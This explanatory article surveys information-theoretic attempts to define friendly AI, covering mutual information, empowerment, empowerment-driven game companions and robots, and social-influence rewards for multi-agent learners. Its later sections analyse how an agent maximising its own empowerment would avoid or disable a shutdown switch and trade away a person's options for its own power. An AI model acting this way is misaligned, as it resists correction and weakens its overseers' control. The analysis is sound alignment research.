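# Mutual Information and Mutual Empowerment as Definitions of Friendly AI

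## What friendliness, mutual information and empowerment mean

Friendly artificial intelligence (friendly AI) reliably benefits the people it affects and does not harm them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), introduced the term in 2001 for the problem of designing a very capable machine with benevolent goals. A smaller line of research has since tried to define benevolence mathematically, using a quantity that can be specified without reference to what people value. Most of the proposed quantities come from information theory. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and empowerment measures how much an agent's actions could change its future. It is an open question whether any such quantity captures what it means to be good for someone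 else, and how a general-purpose system would behave if it maximised one.

### Yudkowsky's term

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, applied the term "Friendly AI" to systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Such a system is Friendly (his capital) if its actions benefit humans and do not harm them. He wanted the definition to hold however far a system exceeds human ability, so he ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false. The word describes outward behaviour, so a Friendly AI need not have anything like the human instinct for friendship, as long as a person who watched what it did would call it friendly.

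Yudkowsky admitted that he had not settled which behaviour counts as Friendly. He wrote that twenty futurists would give twenty answers, partly because one pictures an AI running a city's traffic lights and another pictures one managing all the matter in a solar system. Some of the disagreement is about facts. He imagines a planet where two parties fight bitterly over whether cars should keep left or right, although both want fewer accidents. A Friendly traffic controller there sends cars to whichever side in fact has fewer. Other disagreements are harder to resolve. His glossary gives an intuitive description of a Friendly AI as one that does what you ask as long as nobody else gets hurt, and that causes no involuntary pain or death. He said he meant a similar one-line summary for fellow humans, who already have the judgement needed to fill it in, and not for a young AI, which does not.

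Yudkowsky's own answer was to have the AI learn what friendliness is. Its top-level goals would be revisable hypotheses about friendliness, and it would treat what its programmers told it as evidence. It would ultimately ground its judgement in what nearly all humans share. Yudkowsky pictured adding everyone's preferences together, so that the selfish parts, which favour different people, cancel out and the altruistic parts accumulate. The AI would have to get a great deal of human psychology right before this definition was of any use.

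### Why some researchers want to leave values out

Empowerment was first proposed for a purpose other than defining friendly AI. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv objected to the usual way of building adaptive systems, in which a designer writes a utility function (a rule that scores situations) for one machine and one task, then has to write another for the next. They looked for a single function that would suit any creature. Their companion paper *Empowerment*, from the same year, listed some things that creatures seem to seek, such as sugar for a bacterium, social rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person, all of which bring more options. Othello players similarly found that it helps to keep the number of available moves high, whatever the plan.

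Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) use a corkscrew as an example in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field. Most people would rather own one than not, and they can tell this without having a bottle to open or working through the possible courses of their lives. Salge and colleagues say a measure of such preparedness should be local, so that an agent can compute it from what it knows of its surroundings; universal, so that it applies to any agent in any world that can be described with probabilities; and independent of the task.

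These papers are about what an agent might want for itself, but the corkscrew problem also arises for an AI that has to help a stranger. The AI does not know what the stranger wants, and a guess may be badly wrong, but it can perhaps work out that a stranger can do more things with a corkscrew than without one. This requires a model of actions and their effects but no theory of human values, and the same calculation would work for a child, a dog or another program. Because the later proposals are this general, friendliness in them means that an AI is reliably good for the other agents its actions affect, human or not.

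Salge and colleagues note a clear reason not to use empowerment in some cases. A machine that maximises options will not seek a state with few options, even if somebody wants that state, such as sitting in a quiet room at the end of a corridor.

### Mutual information and channel capacity

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, starts from a measure of uncertainty. Let X be a variable that takes each value x with probability p(x). Its entropy is

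H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, since one can nearly always guess the result, and a coin with two heads has none. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about a variable Y that remains, on average, after one has learned X:

H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x) Σ p(y|x) log₂ p(y|x).

The difference between the two is the mutual information of X and Y:

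I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Mutual information is the average number of bits of information that learning one variable gives about another. It is symmetric, so learning X gives as much information about Y as learning Y gives about X. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) describes it as the distance between how the two variables occur together and how they would if they were independent. If they are independent, it is zero.

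Now let X be something that a sender chooses and Y what arrives at the other end. The probabilities p(y|x) describe the link between them, which engineers call a channel. Mutual information depends on the channel and also on how often the sender uses each input. Channel capacity depends on the channel alone, because it takes the best case over all ways of choosing the input:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y).

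Suppose a person in a hall can use either of two working doors, left or right, each leading to its own room, but always takes the left one. Because the choice never varies, it has zero entropy, and the mutual information between choice and room is 0 bits. An observer learns nothing from seeing which room the person enters. The capacity is still 1 bit, because the mutual information would be 1 bit if the person chose by tossing a fair coin.

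Now suppose the doors are unreliable, and one time in ten a choice takes the person to the other room. Knowing the choice then leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the entropy of the nine-in-ten coin. Information is greatest when the person chooses both doors equally often, which gives the outcome 1 bit of entropy, so the capacity is 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits. A 10% failure rate therefore reduces the capacity by nearly half. If a failed attempt instead left the person in the hall, where anyone could see that it had failed, the capacity would be 0.9 bits.

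| Doors | How the person chooses | Mutual information | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | Always left | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Both work | Left nine times in ten | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| Both work | Left half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Wrong room one time in ten | Always left | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Wrong room one time in ten | Left nine times in ten | 0.21 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Wrong room one time in ten | Left half the time | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |

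If the doors deliver the wrong room half the time, the capacity drops to zero. If they deliver the wrong room every time, the capacity returns to 1 bit, because a person who knew about the swap could choose the opposite door. A person who did not know would always end up in the wrong room. Neither mutual information nor capacity includes a term for which room the person wanted.

Capacity has a causal direction, which mutual information lacks. A thermometer's reading and the temperature of a room share a lot of information, but nobody can warm the room by pushing the needle. Klyubin and colleagues stress in both of their 2005 papers that mutual information is symmetric and so carries no notion of cause, whereas capacity assumes full control over the input. Salge and colleagues explain that finding the channel from X to Y requires setting X and observing Y, because a record of X and Y occurring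 together may reflect a common cause. Measured this way, the channel from the needle to the room's temperature has zero capacity.

### Empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment as the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions, through the world, to what the agent later senses. Write A for a sequence of n actions that starts at time t, and S for the state of the agent's sensor n steps later. Then

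E = max over p(a) of I(A; S at time t+n).

Taking the maximum assumes that the agent can perform any sequence of actions, whatever its habits or plans. In the original version, the agent also fixes the sequence in advance and does not react to what it sees while acting, which engineers call open-loop control. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same sensation has zero empowerment. So does a dead agent, because nothing it could do makes a difference any more, and Klyubin and colleagues suggest that the calculation could account for predators in this way.

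Empowerment is a score for a situation and does not prescribe the actions that attain the maximum. In the hall with two working doors, an agent would reach capacity by repeatedly choosing between the doors by coin toss, but an agent that seeks empowerment has no reason to do that. It compares the places it could go and moves to the one from which it could do the most. Klyubin and colleagues sum up this policy as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

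When each action has only one possible result, H(S|A) is zero. The entropy of the result is greatest when all reachable states are equally likely, so empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

For example, an agent on a flat grid of square cells senses its own position and has five possible actions at each step. It can move to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay put. Two steps allow 25 sequences of actions. From an open cell, these lead to 13 different cells, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. In a corner, where a move into the wall leaves the agent where it was, the same 25 sequences lead to only 6 cells, and its empowerment falls to 2.58 bits. Empowerment therefore depends on how many different outcomes the agent's actions can produce, and not just on how many actions it has.

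Whoever calculates empowerment chooses the number of steps, or time horizon, and this choice affects the result. On an unbounded grid the agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, so empowerment rises from 2.32 bits for one step to 5.93 for five. Where there are walls, the horizon can also change which places score highest. For example, an agent might start in the middle of a sealed, plus-shaped chamber of five cells or in the middle of a long, narrow corridor. With one step it can reach five cells in the chamber and three in the corridor. With two steps it can reach five in either, and with three it can reach seven in the corridor but still only five in the chamber. A very long horizon can erase the differences between places. In a bare room of ten cells by ten, an agent with 18 steps can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores 6.64 bits. Klyubin and colleagues computed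 the values for a maze of that size. One-step empowerment ranged from 1 bit in the dead ends to 2.32 at open crossings, and ten-step empowerment from 4.50 to 6.41 bits. Ten-step empowerment also roughly tracked how close a cell is, on average, to all the others.

Someone also has to choose what the agent senses. Klyubin and colleagues put a pushable box on the grid. When the sensor registered the positions of both the agent and the box, five-step empowerment rose near the box, from 5.93 to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could bring about different arrangements of itself and the box. When the sensor registered only the agent's position, the box made no difference and empowerment was 5.93 bits across the whole grid. Their companion paper gives the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The two actions differ if one counts what the hands feel, but not if one counts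 only which page lies open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, treat the choice of sensor as a useful means of control, since a sensor restricted to location yields an agent concerned only with where it could go. But this choice can also introduce the designer's view of what matters into a measure that is supposed to work without one.

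When actions have uncertain effects, counting is not enough to find the capacity, so it is usually computed with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. The algorithm starts by giving every action (or sequence of actions) the same probability, then measures how far each one's results differ from the average results of all of them. It shifts probability towards the actions that differ most, recomputes the average, and repeats this until its estimate of the capacity stops changing. For example, suppose the person with the unreliable doors also has a button that sends them to either room at random. The button's results are the same as the average, so the algorithm gives it less weight each round, and the capacity stays at 0.53 bits.

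The example illustrates Kiefer's reading of empowerment as a combination of variety and control. An agent has no empowerment if it cannot influence which of many possible outcomes occurs, or if only one outcome is possible. The computation required limits how far ahead empowerment can be calculated in practice. With five actions there are 25 sequences of two steps and nearly ten million of ten, and Salge and colleagues report that exact calculation in noisy worlds soon becomes infeasible as the horizon grows. Work on larger problems therefore relies on approximations.

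### Where the proposals part ways

All of this describes one agent alone in its world, and friendliness takes at least two. According to *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the single-agent definition does not extend directly to several agents that interact. The doors show why. If an assistant has the keys, the person's channel from choice to room depends on what the assistant does. An assistant that repairs the unreliable doors raises the person's capacity from 0.53 bits to 1, and one that locks both doors brings it down to zero. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, handle the dependence by fixing the assistant's policy and averaging over the actions it would take:

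p(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b).

Here a is the person's action, b is the assistant's action, π is the assistant's policy, and P is the rule by which the two actions together change the state from s to s′. The person's empowerment therefore depends on the assistant's policy, so an assistant could try to increase it.

A designer can choose whose empowerment the AI maximizes. The actions at one end of the channel and the later states at the other can both belong to the AI, in which case it keeps its own options open regardless of the effect on anyone else. They can also both belong to the person. If the channel runs from one agent's actions to the other's later states, the quantity is called transfer empowerment. Several proposals use a weighted sum of these quantities, and the weights determine whose options take priority when they conflict.

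A second agent makes it harder to decide which outcomes to count. Suppose the assistant locks only the right-hand door. A person who tries it now stays in the hall. The hall and the left-hand room are two distinguishable outcomes, so the capacity is still 1 bit and, by that count, the person has lost nothing. Some versions of empowerment count only the final state. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count the whole course of events and let the person react along the way, which can raise the capacity but never lower it.

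Proposals also differ over whether to measure realised influence or potential influence. Realised influence depends on what the person actually does, so somebody with settled tastes who always takes the left door appears as powerless as a prisoner. An assistant rewarded on this measure would gain whenever the person became less predictable, whatever the reason. A measure of potential influence avoids that mistake, but it gives full credit for options that nobody would ever want.

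Empowerment contains no variable for the person's goals, so the person in the hall still has 1 bit of empowerment after an assistant bricks up the room on the left and opens a new one that the person has no use for. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider two other measures that do include goals. Goal revelation measures how much an observer can learn about the person's hidden goal from the course of events. Goal-attainment capability measures how likely the person would be to reach each goal on a list of possible goals if they pursued it. Neither requires the AI to know which goal the person holds, although somebody has to draw up the list.

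## A game companion that protects both its own and the player's options

Many video games give the player a computer-controlled ally, and developers usually script its behaviour by hand. The script fails when a player or a level generator produces a situation its author did not foresee. In some earlier projects, the ally instead guessed the player's goal and acted to help with it. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, designed an ally that does not use the player's goals. They argued that raising the empowerment of someone who has goals amounts to supporting that person, whatever the goals are. They gave the ally three duties, in order of importance: keep the player able to play, support the player without getting in the way, and stay in working order so that it can keep helping.

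### The companion's rule

Under their rule, coupled empowerment maximisation, the companion chooses the action a with the highest value of

α_P · Ē_P(a) + α_C · Ē_C(a) + α_T · Ē_T(a).

E_P is the player's empowerment, E_C is the companion's own, and E_T is the transfer empowerment from the companion's actions to the player's sensors. The bars mark averages over the situations that might follow the action, and the α's are weights that the designer sets. The transfer term keeps the companion where it can affect the player. The companion may be most useful far from the player, for example at a terminal from which it can unlock doors.

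The game is a simple dungeon crawler in which the player must reach a goal through rooms and corridors. Each character can step in four directions, shoot the way it is facing, or wait. The player moves first in each round, then the companion, then the enemies, which always chase or shoot at the nearest opponent. For each of its possible actions, the companion predicts the enemies' response and computes the player's empowerment at the player's next turn. It then goes through the player's possible replies and computes the other two terms at its own next turn. Guckelsberger and colleagues found by trial and error that weights of 0.5 for the player, 0.2 for the companion and 0.3 for transfer worked in all their scenes, with empowerment calculated over two actions.

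In the first scene, an enemy was about to shoot the player. The companion killed the enemy whenever the weight on the player's empowerment was above zero, whatever the other two weights were, and even if the enemy posed no threat to the companion. At a weight of zero, the companion had no reason to intervene, because each character sensed only its own health, so the player's death would not affect the companion's own empowerment.

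The transfer weight mattered most in a scene with two rooms joined by a narrow corridor. Empowerment is low in the corridor because a character there cannot move sideways, so a companion that maximised only its own empowerment would stay in the middle of the first room. With a transfer weight of at least 0.3, the companion followed the player through. In the open, a companion on an adjacent cell reduces the player's possible moves, so it tended to stand diagonally from the player, still close enough to have an effect.

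The companion failed to protect the player from injuries unless it looked ahead more steps than the player had health points. In many games a wounded character moves and shoots as well as a healthy one, so a wound doesn't change empowerment until death comes within the time horizon. Salge told Quanta Magazine, in *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017), that the companion sometimes shot the player because hitting or missing made no difference to the score.

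Guckelsberger and colleagues fixed this by making actions fail more often as health falls. A character at half health fails half the time, and a failed action has the same effect as waiting. In the hall with two working doors, a person in that condition would have a capacity of 0.5 bits instead of 1. With this change, the companion protected the player from wounds as well as death. The fix treats harm as lost ability, so an injury that hurts without limiting what the player can do would still not reduce the player's capacity.

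### A player who might do anything

The companion has to predict the player's next move, and at first it treated every possible move as equally likely. The player has a gun, so this model always included some chance that the player would shoot the companion, and the companion kept out of the line of fire and sometimes fled. Salge described it to Quanta Magazine as "very afraid of you", because it in effect modelled the player as a psychopath.

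As an invented example, suppose the companion has one health point left and can stand in a useful spot in front of the player. Five of the player's six actions would leave the companion with 3 bits of empowerment, and the sixth, shooting, would leave it with none, so the average is 2.5 bits. A spot out of range with 2.8 bits scores higher. Based on this term alone, the companion would move there, even if no real player would fire.

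Guckelsberger and colleagues responded with what Salge later called a trust assumption. Before averaging, the companion discards any player action that would reduce the companion's empowerment from above zero to zero with probability greater than a threshold τ. It keeps actions that are unlikely to kill it, since these might help the player a lot. In the example, the useful spot is now worth the full 3 bits, and the companion stays. Because the filter removes only deadly actions, it has no effect when the companion has plenty of health.

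Guckelsberger and colleagues consider some coordination of this kind strictly necessary for supportive behaviour. They suggested grading it, so that the companion would expect helpful actions more often than harmful ones, and learning from real players how they tend to act. In the version they ran, the designer built the trust in, so the companion would be unprepared for a player who turned on it. The formula therefore needs a theory of how the player will act, though not of what the player values. Changing the assumed player from random to trusted was enough to change whom the companion avoided.

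### How the weights settle conflicts

Suppose the companion must choose between an action that favours its own options and one that favours the player's. The numbers are again invented, and the transfer term is the same for both actions.

| Action | Companion's empowerment | Player's empowerment | Total with equal weights | Total with the player's weight doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1 bit | 4 | 5 |
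| B | 1 bit | 2.5 bits | 3.5 | 6 |

With equal weights, the companion chooses A, which is better for itself, but it chooses B if the player's weight is doubled. It switches to B once the player's weight exceeds 4/3 of its own, because B gives the companion 2 fewer bits than A and the player 1.5 more. Information theory does not determine a correct ratio, so the designer has to decide how much of one party's freedom is worth giving up for the other's. That decision is a value judgement, even though it does not mention any particular goal.

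Guckelsberger and colleagues built a scene with such a conflict, in which one enemy threatens the companion and another threatens the player. When the companion faced death and the player only a wound, the companion saved itself first, let the player take the hit, and then killed the player's attacker before a second shot could kill the player. When the player had one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself, both at the default weights and when the player's weight was higher. Salge and Polani later defended the first choice from the player's point of view, arguing that keeping a companion may be worth losing a health point.

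The same formula can produce an enemy. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, set the player's weight to −0.5, the character's own to 0.5 and transfer to 0.1. The character sought to increase its own options and reduce the player's. The transfer weight stayed positive because an enemy also has to stay within reach of the player. Transfer empowerment from the AI to a person therefore measures how much the AI could affect that person, for better or worse. Only the sign of the player's weight determines whether the character is a companion or an enemy.

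The evidence that the positive sign produces real help is weak. The 2016 paper describes behaviour in a few purpose-built scenes, with no human players. *A quantitative study of interactions between coupled empowerment maximising and general game playing agents*, a master's thesis at Aalto University that Guckelsberger advised, measured the effect over 39,240 runs on 120 maps. A search algorithm played the game alongside three versions of the character. The hostile version lowered the player's score compared with a character that acted at random, but supportive behaviour did not emerge. The thesis tested only one game with an artificial player, so it does not refute the idea. But scoring points requires particular options, and a companion that increases the player's total number of options may not add the ones the player needs.

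### Three empowerment terms for Asimov's Three Laws

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, extended the idea from games to robots. In Isaac Asimov's science fiction, three laws require robots to avoid harming people, obey them and protect themselves, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani objected that such laws depend on words like "harm", which robots cannot relate to their own sensors and whose meaning people dispute in court. They instead matched each law to a channel capacity.

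| Asimov's law | Empowerment term | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| First: do not injure a person or, through inaction, let one come to harm | Human empowerment | Person's actions to person's sensors |
| Second: obey people, unless this conflicts with the First Law | Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | Person's actions to robot's sensors |
| Third: protect yourself, unless this conflicts with the first two | Robot empowerment | Robot's actions to robot's sensors |

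They offered the terms as rules of thumb for a robot that already has another main job. They did not claim to reproduce the laws exactly or give a complete account of ethical behaviour.

In the First Law simulation, a person stands near a laser beam that blocks the way. The robot can block the beam with its body and is not affected by it. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, since the person can then walk past. This is true only when the person is close enough to cross the beam within the time horizon, so the robot has a reason to help only when the person could use the help. If the robot stands right beside the person, it lowers the person's empowerment by getting in the way.

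For the Third Law, Salge and Polani cited a physical robot that followed a person while trying to preserve its own empowerment. It kept away from walls and would not enter a narrow passage between itself and the person. Its designers had separately programmed it to follow the person, and empowerment only shaped its route. A robot's own empowerment gives it no reason to approach people unless they can do something for it, such as repair it, and an unpredictable person makes the robot's future harder to control.

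The Second Law term reverses the game companion's transfer channel, so that it runs from the person's actions to the robot's sensors. Salge and Polani gave two reasons for preferring this direction. First, a person's action can reach the robot's sensors directly or through the robot's response to it, and the robot can adjust its responses to strengthen the second path. In the other direction, the person would have to adjust. Second, when the two share control over something, such as the robot's position, more control for one leaves less for the other. A robot rewarded for its influence on a person therefore has a reason to take that control.

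In Salge and Polani's simulation of this term, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see the person, so transfer empowerment is high wherever there is a clear line of sight, even at a distance. They suggested that people could learn to direct such a robot by gesture. The measure requires only that the robot respond consistently, not that its response fit the gesture. A robot that always moved left when the person pointed right would score as well as one that moved right, just as swapped doors have the same capacity as correct ones. The term therefore rewards the robot for being controllable, which makes obedience possible but is not the same as obeying.

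If the robot and the person both sensed the whole world, human empowerment (the First Law term) and human-to-robot transfer empowerment (the Second Law term) would be equal. Salge and Polani kept them distinct by having the robot and the person each sense only their own position. The robot also needs to recognise people, know what they can do and perceive, and use a suitable time horizon. If it looks only a few steps ahead, it may stop a bullet, but when a rule restricts people now to prevent damage years later, the robot would detect only the restriction.

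### Rewarding agents for responding to each other

A later project used the transfer channel to make artificial agents better teammates. Agents that train together often learn to rely on their partners' habits, and then fail when a partner changes. Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, added a bonus for responsiveness to the reward for the task. For an agent k that acts and an agent j that acts next, it is

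E(k→j) = max over k's choices of I(k's action at time t; j's action at time t+1).

The channel ends at j's action, whereas Salge and Polani's ended at a sensor. Because j controls its own actions, k can affect them only if j notices k and responds. The bonus measures potential influence, so k does not have to keep varying its behaviour to earn it.

In one test, a speaker that cannot move sends symbols to guide a listener to a target. With six landmarks, only five symbols, and obstacles that only the speaker can see, listeners trained with the bonus reached the target in 61.1% of episodes, compared with 40.5% for those trained with MADDPG, a standard method for training several agents together. The bonus made almost no difference (91.1% against 92.0%) in an easier version with three landmarks, three symbols and no obstacles, where the listener had less to learn from the speaker.

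Van der Heiden and colleagues also tried joint empowerment, the capacity from all the agents' combined actions to the next state of the world, which takes less computation for large groups. In a task where three agents had to spread out over three landmarks, this bonus raised the share of successful episodes from 80.5% under MADDPG to 95.9% and cut the collision rate from 53.3% to 13.3%. Among three simulated cars on a road with junctions, the collision rate fell from 12.7% to 5.6%.

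These agents shared a task reward, which van der Heiden and colleagues rely on to select useful reactions. They acknowledge that the bonus does not reflect whether a reaction is good, and they left cooperation with people to future work. Joint empowerment is also limited as a guide to friendliness because it does not depend on who holds the options. Three agents that each choose between two doors can produce eight outcomes, or 3 bits. The total is still 3 bits if one agent chooses among eight doors and the other two can do nothing, so one member could take all the options without reducing the group's joint empowerment.

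### Whether the AI's own empowerment should count

The argument for counting the AI's own empowerment is that a broken companion can't help the player. A companion that looks only two steps ahead may not foresee how its loss would harm the player later, and giving weight to its own survival compensates for this. Salge and Polani give the example of a robot that must either scratch one person or let every robot on Earth be destroyed. Asimov's ranking of his laws, read strictly, requires the robot to avoid the scratch. Salge and Polani would rather it scratched the person, because losing all robots would leave people less protected and with much to rebuild. Strictly ranking the three empowerment terms would cause a similar problem. Human empowerment nearly always differs at least slightly between two actions, so the other terms would almost never affect the choice.

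But the same term rewards the AI for gaining power whether or not anybody benefits. At the default weights of 0.5 for the player's empowerment and 0.2 for the companion's, one bit of the player's counts as much as 2.5 bits of the companion's. A player who can reach 13 different outcomes has 3.70 bits. Ignoring transfer, the companion would sacrifice all of the player's empowerment to gain more than 9.25 bits of its own, which means multiplying the number of outcomes it can reach by about 600. That isn't possible in a small dungeon where both characters have the same few moves, but it might be for a system with far more ways of acting than the person beside it. A larger weight on the person's empowerment increases the gain required but does not rule out the exchange.

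A sharper conflict appears in Salge and Polani's simulations, where one robot shuts down automatically whenever a person comes within a fixed distance. The robot's empowerment is zero inside that circle and reduced just outside it, where the person can stop it by stepping forward. A robot that maximised its own empowerment would keep away from anyone who could stop it. The person's ability to stop the robot also makes human-to-robot transfer empowerment higher at the edge of the circle. The Second Law term therefore favours keeping the off switch within reach, while the Third Law term favours avoiding it. If the robot could disable the switch, doing so would raise its own empowerment and reduce the person's control over it.

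Quanta Magazine raised a similar worry, that empowerment sounds like a recipe for the powerful, self-interested systems that the philosopher Nick Bostrom fears. Salge's answer was to have the agent look after someone else's empowerment too, and the game companion gives the player's empowerment more weight than its own. On this view, the agent's friendliness comes from the weight it gives the other person's empowerment. The 2016 companion and the 2018 enemy both give positive weight to their own empowerment, and the enemy gives it more, so that weight cannot be what makes the companion friendly. An agent's concern for its own empowerment is better understood as a way to keep a helper working than as part of the definition of friendliness.

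Salge and Polani come close to this view. They conjecture that a robot that maximised only human empowerment over a long enough horizon would preserve itself and stay responsive, because people would have fewer options without it. It would then protect itself only as far as that served people, and the designer would not have to choose a weight. They did not test this, and their simulations look only a few steps ahead. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) left the assistant's own empowerment out of the objective and counted only the human's. This does not remove every reason to seek power, because an assistant that can do more may also be able to open more options for the person it serves.

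## Agents rewarded for influencing or predicting one another

Empowerment measures what an agent could do. Mutual information can also be used more literally, to measure how much two agents' actual behaviour depends on each other and to reward them for increasing that dependence. This appeals to people who build teams of artificial agents, because teammates that ignore each other can hardly coordinate. As a definition of friendliness, it would also require only a model of how each agent responds to the other, with no list of options or goals.

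### A reward for changing what another agent does

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents extra reward when their actions changed what other agents did. At each step, agent k receives

r = w₁ · e + w₂ · c,

where e is its own reward from the game, c is its influence on the others, and the w's are weights.

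The influence term compares what happened with what might have happened. Suppose agent j sees k's action before choosing its own. The calculation starts with the probabilities of j's possible actions given what k actually did. It then substitutes other actions that k could have taken, finds j's probabilities after each, and averages them according to how likely k was to take each action. This average describes how j would behave if it knew nothing of k's choice. The influence of k on j is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

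c = Σ p(a_j | a_k, s) log₂ [ p(a_j | a_k, s) / p(a_j | s) ].

The sum runs over j's actions, and k adds up the result for every other agent.

For example, suppose k moves one time in ten. If k moves, j moves with probability 0.9, and if k stays still, j moves with probability 0.1. Overall, j moves 18% of the time. A move by k earns 1.79 bits because it raises the probability that j moves from 18% to 90%, while staying still earns only 0.04 bits. The average, weighted by how often k does each, is 0.21 bits, which is the mutual information between the two agents' actions. Jaques and colleagues prove that the expected reward always equals this mutual information. They used the step-by-step version because it shows an agent which of its actions had the effect.

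This reward measures the influence k actually has on j, unlike the responsiveness bonus of van der Heiden and colleagues. If k always moved, it would earn nothing, however closely j followed.

### Apples, a river and a trapped agent

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two games for five agents. An agent gets 1 point for each apple it collects, and it can fire a beam that takes 1 point from itself and 50 from its target. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and nobody can pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and agents that pick too quickly destroy the supply. Each agent gains in the short term by letting others clean or hold back, but they all do better when more of them cooperate.

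The basic version of the reward used direct access to the other agents' policies. In a second version, agents also exchanged symbols, and the influence reward trained only the choice of symbol. In a third, each agent learned a model of how the others behave and used it to calculate its influence. The baselines were A3C, a standard reinforcement learning method, and inequity aversion, an earlier method that penalises agents when their rewards differ too much from the group's.

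| Method | Total reward in Cleanup | Total reward in Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through symbols | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

Every version beat A3C, though none beat inequity aversion in both games. Unlike the influence agents, inequity-averse agents need to see each other's rewards. The scores come from the best settings found in a search, with five random seeds each.

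In one Cleanup run, the influencing agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple. Its neighbours could not see as far, and they learned to treat its movement as a sign that apples had appeared. Jaques and colleagues also built a small test in which one agent is trapped in a box and another can either open the box or eat from an endless supply of apples. A3C agents never opened the box. Agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs, usually within the first few steps, because freeing the trapped agent changes how it behaves.

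A group's total reward can be high even when some agents do badly. Jaques and colleagues discarded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because having one fewer competitor raised the group's total. They also trained agents directly on the group's reward, and in Cleanup every such solution that scored above 20 points left at least one agent with a reward of zero or less. To check that the influence results did not depend on such inequality, they multiplied each total by a measure of equality. The influence agents still scored higher than the A3C agents.

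### Cooperation as correlated action

Cuervo and Alzate (2020), in *Emergent cooperation through mutual information maximization*, went further and built mutual information into a definition of cooperation. They define cooperation as coordinated action that improves the performance of the whole system, and they measure it with the index

ψ = ρ · J.

J is the system's performance, and ρ is the correlation between the agents' actions. In the experiment, J is the average number of apples per agent, and ρ is the average estimated mutual information between each agent's choices and its neighbours' behaviour, divided by the average entropy of the agents' policies.

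Each agent maximised its own expected reward plus 0.1 times the estimated mutual information. Ten agents played a version of Harvest in which an apple has a 10% chance of growing back at each step if more than four others remain nearby, a 1% chance if one or two do, and no chance if none do. An agent hit by the beam is out of play for 25 steps. Cuervo and Alzate trained 30 groups with the information term and 30 without it, all with PPO, a standard training method.

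The groups with the term ended with 293 apples per agent, compared with 212 for the others. They also shared the apples more evenly, scoring 0.95 against 0.75 on an index where 1 means equal shares. Their agents were in play 82% of the time, while agents in the other groups were in play 51% of the time and kept out by the beam for the rest. The cooperation index rose nearly fivefold, from 3.0 to 14.5, but this is weaker evidence. The harvest grew by only 39%, so most of the rise came from correlation, which the algorithm was maximising directly.

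In both kinds of group, the agents first learned to pick faster, then exhausted the apples and started shooting each other. The groups diverged after about 2.7 million of the 10 million steps. Cuervo and Alzate suspect that ordinary learners get stuck in this competitive phase and that the information term helps them get past it. They add that maximising mutual information encourages varied behaviour, and so exploration. Their only comparison was with groups that lacked the term, so it is unclear whether the agents benefited from responding to each other or just from trying more things.

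Cuervo and Alzate state that the index scores independent actions at zero, however good the results. Ten agents that each tended a separate patch of apples and never needed to react to a neighbour would not count as cooperating.

### Agents that seek to be understood

In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) asked whether agents would seek each other out without any external reward for it. They hypothesised that people have one drive to understand others and another to be understood. To test agents with these drives, they simulated a game that psychologists have tried with human pairs. Two players move around a circle, and each feels a buzz on crossing the other player, a "shadow" that keeps a fixed distance from the other player, or a stationary object of its own. All three buzzes feel the same, but only crossing each other makes both players feel one. Human pairs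 spend most of their time interacting with each other.

Fernando and colleagues used a curiosity reward for the drive to understand. Each agent predicted whether it would feel a buzz next, and earned reward for being right when unsure and wrong when confident. Agents with this reward showed no overall preference for each other, since shadows and objects could also surprise them.

The drive to be understood uses mutual information in two directions. The influence part measures how well the buzzes an agent actively causes predict the ones it then receives while staying still. The "impressionability" part measures how well the buzzes it receives predict the ones it causes next. The reward is the recent increase in the two quantities. Agents trained this way interacted mostly with each other. They still did so when Fernando and colleagues added a two-step delay between seeing and acting, which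 meant an agent could keep in time with its partner only by anticipating it.

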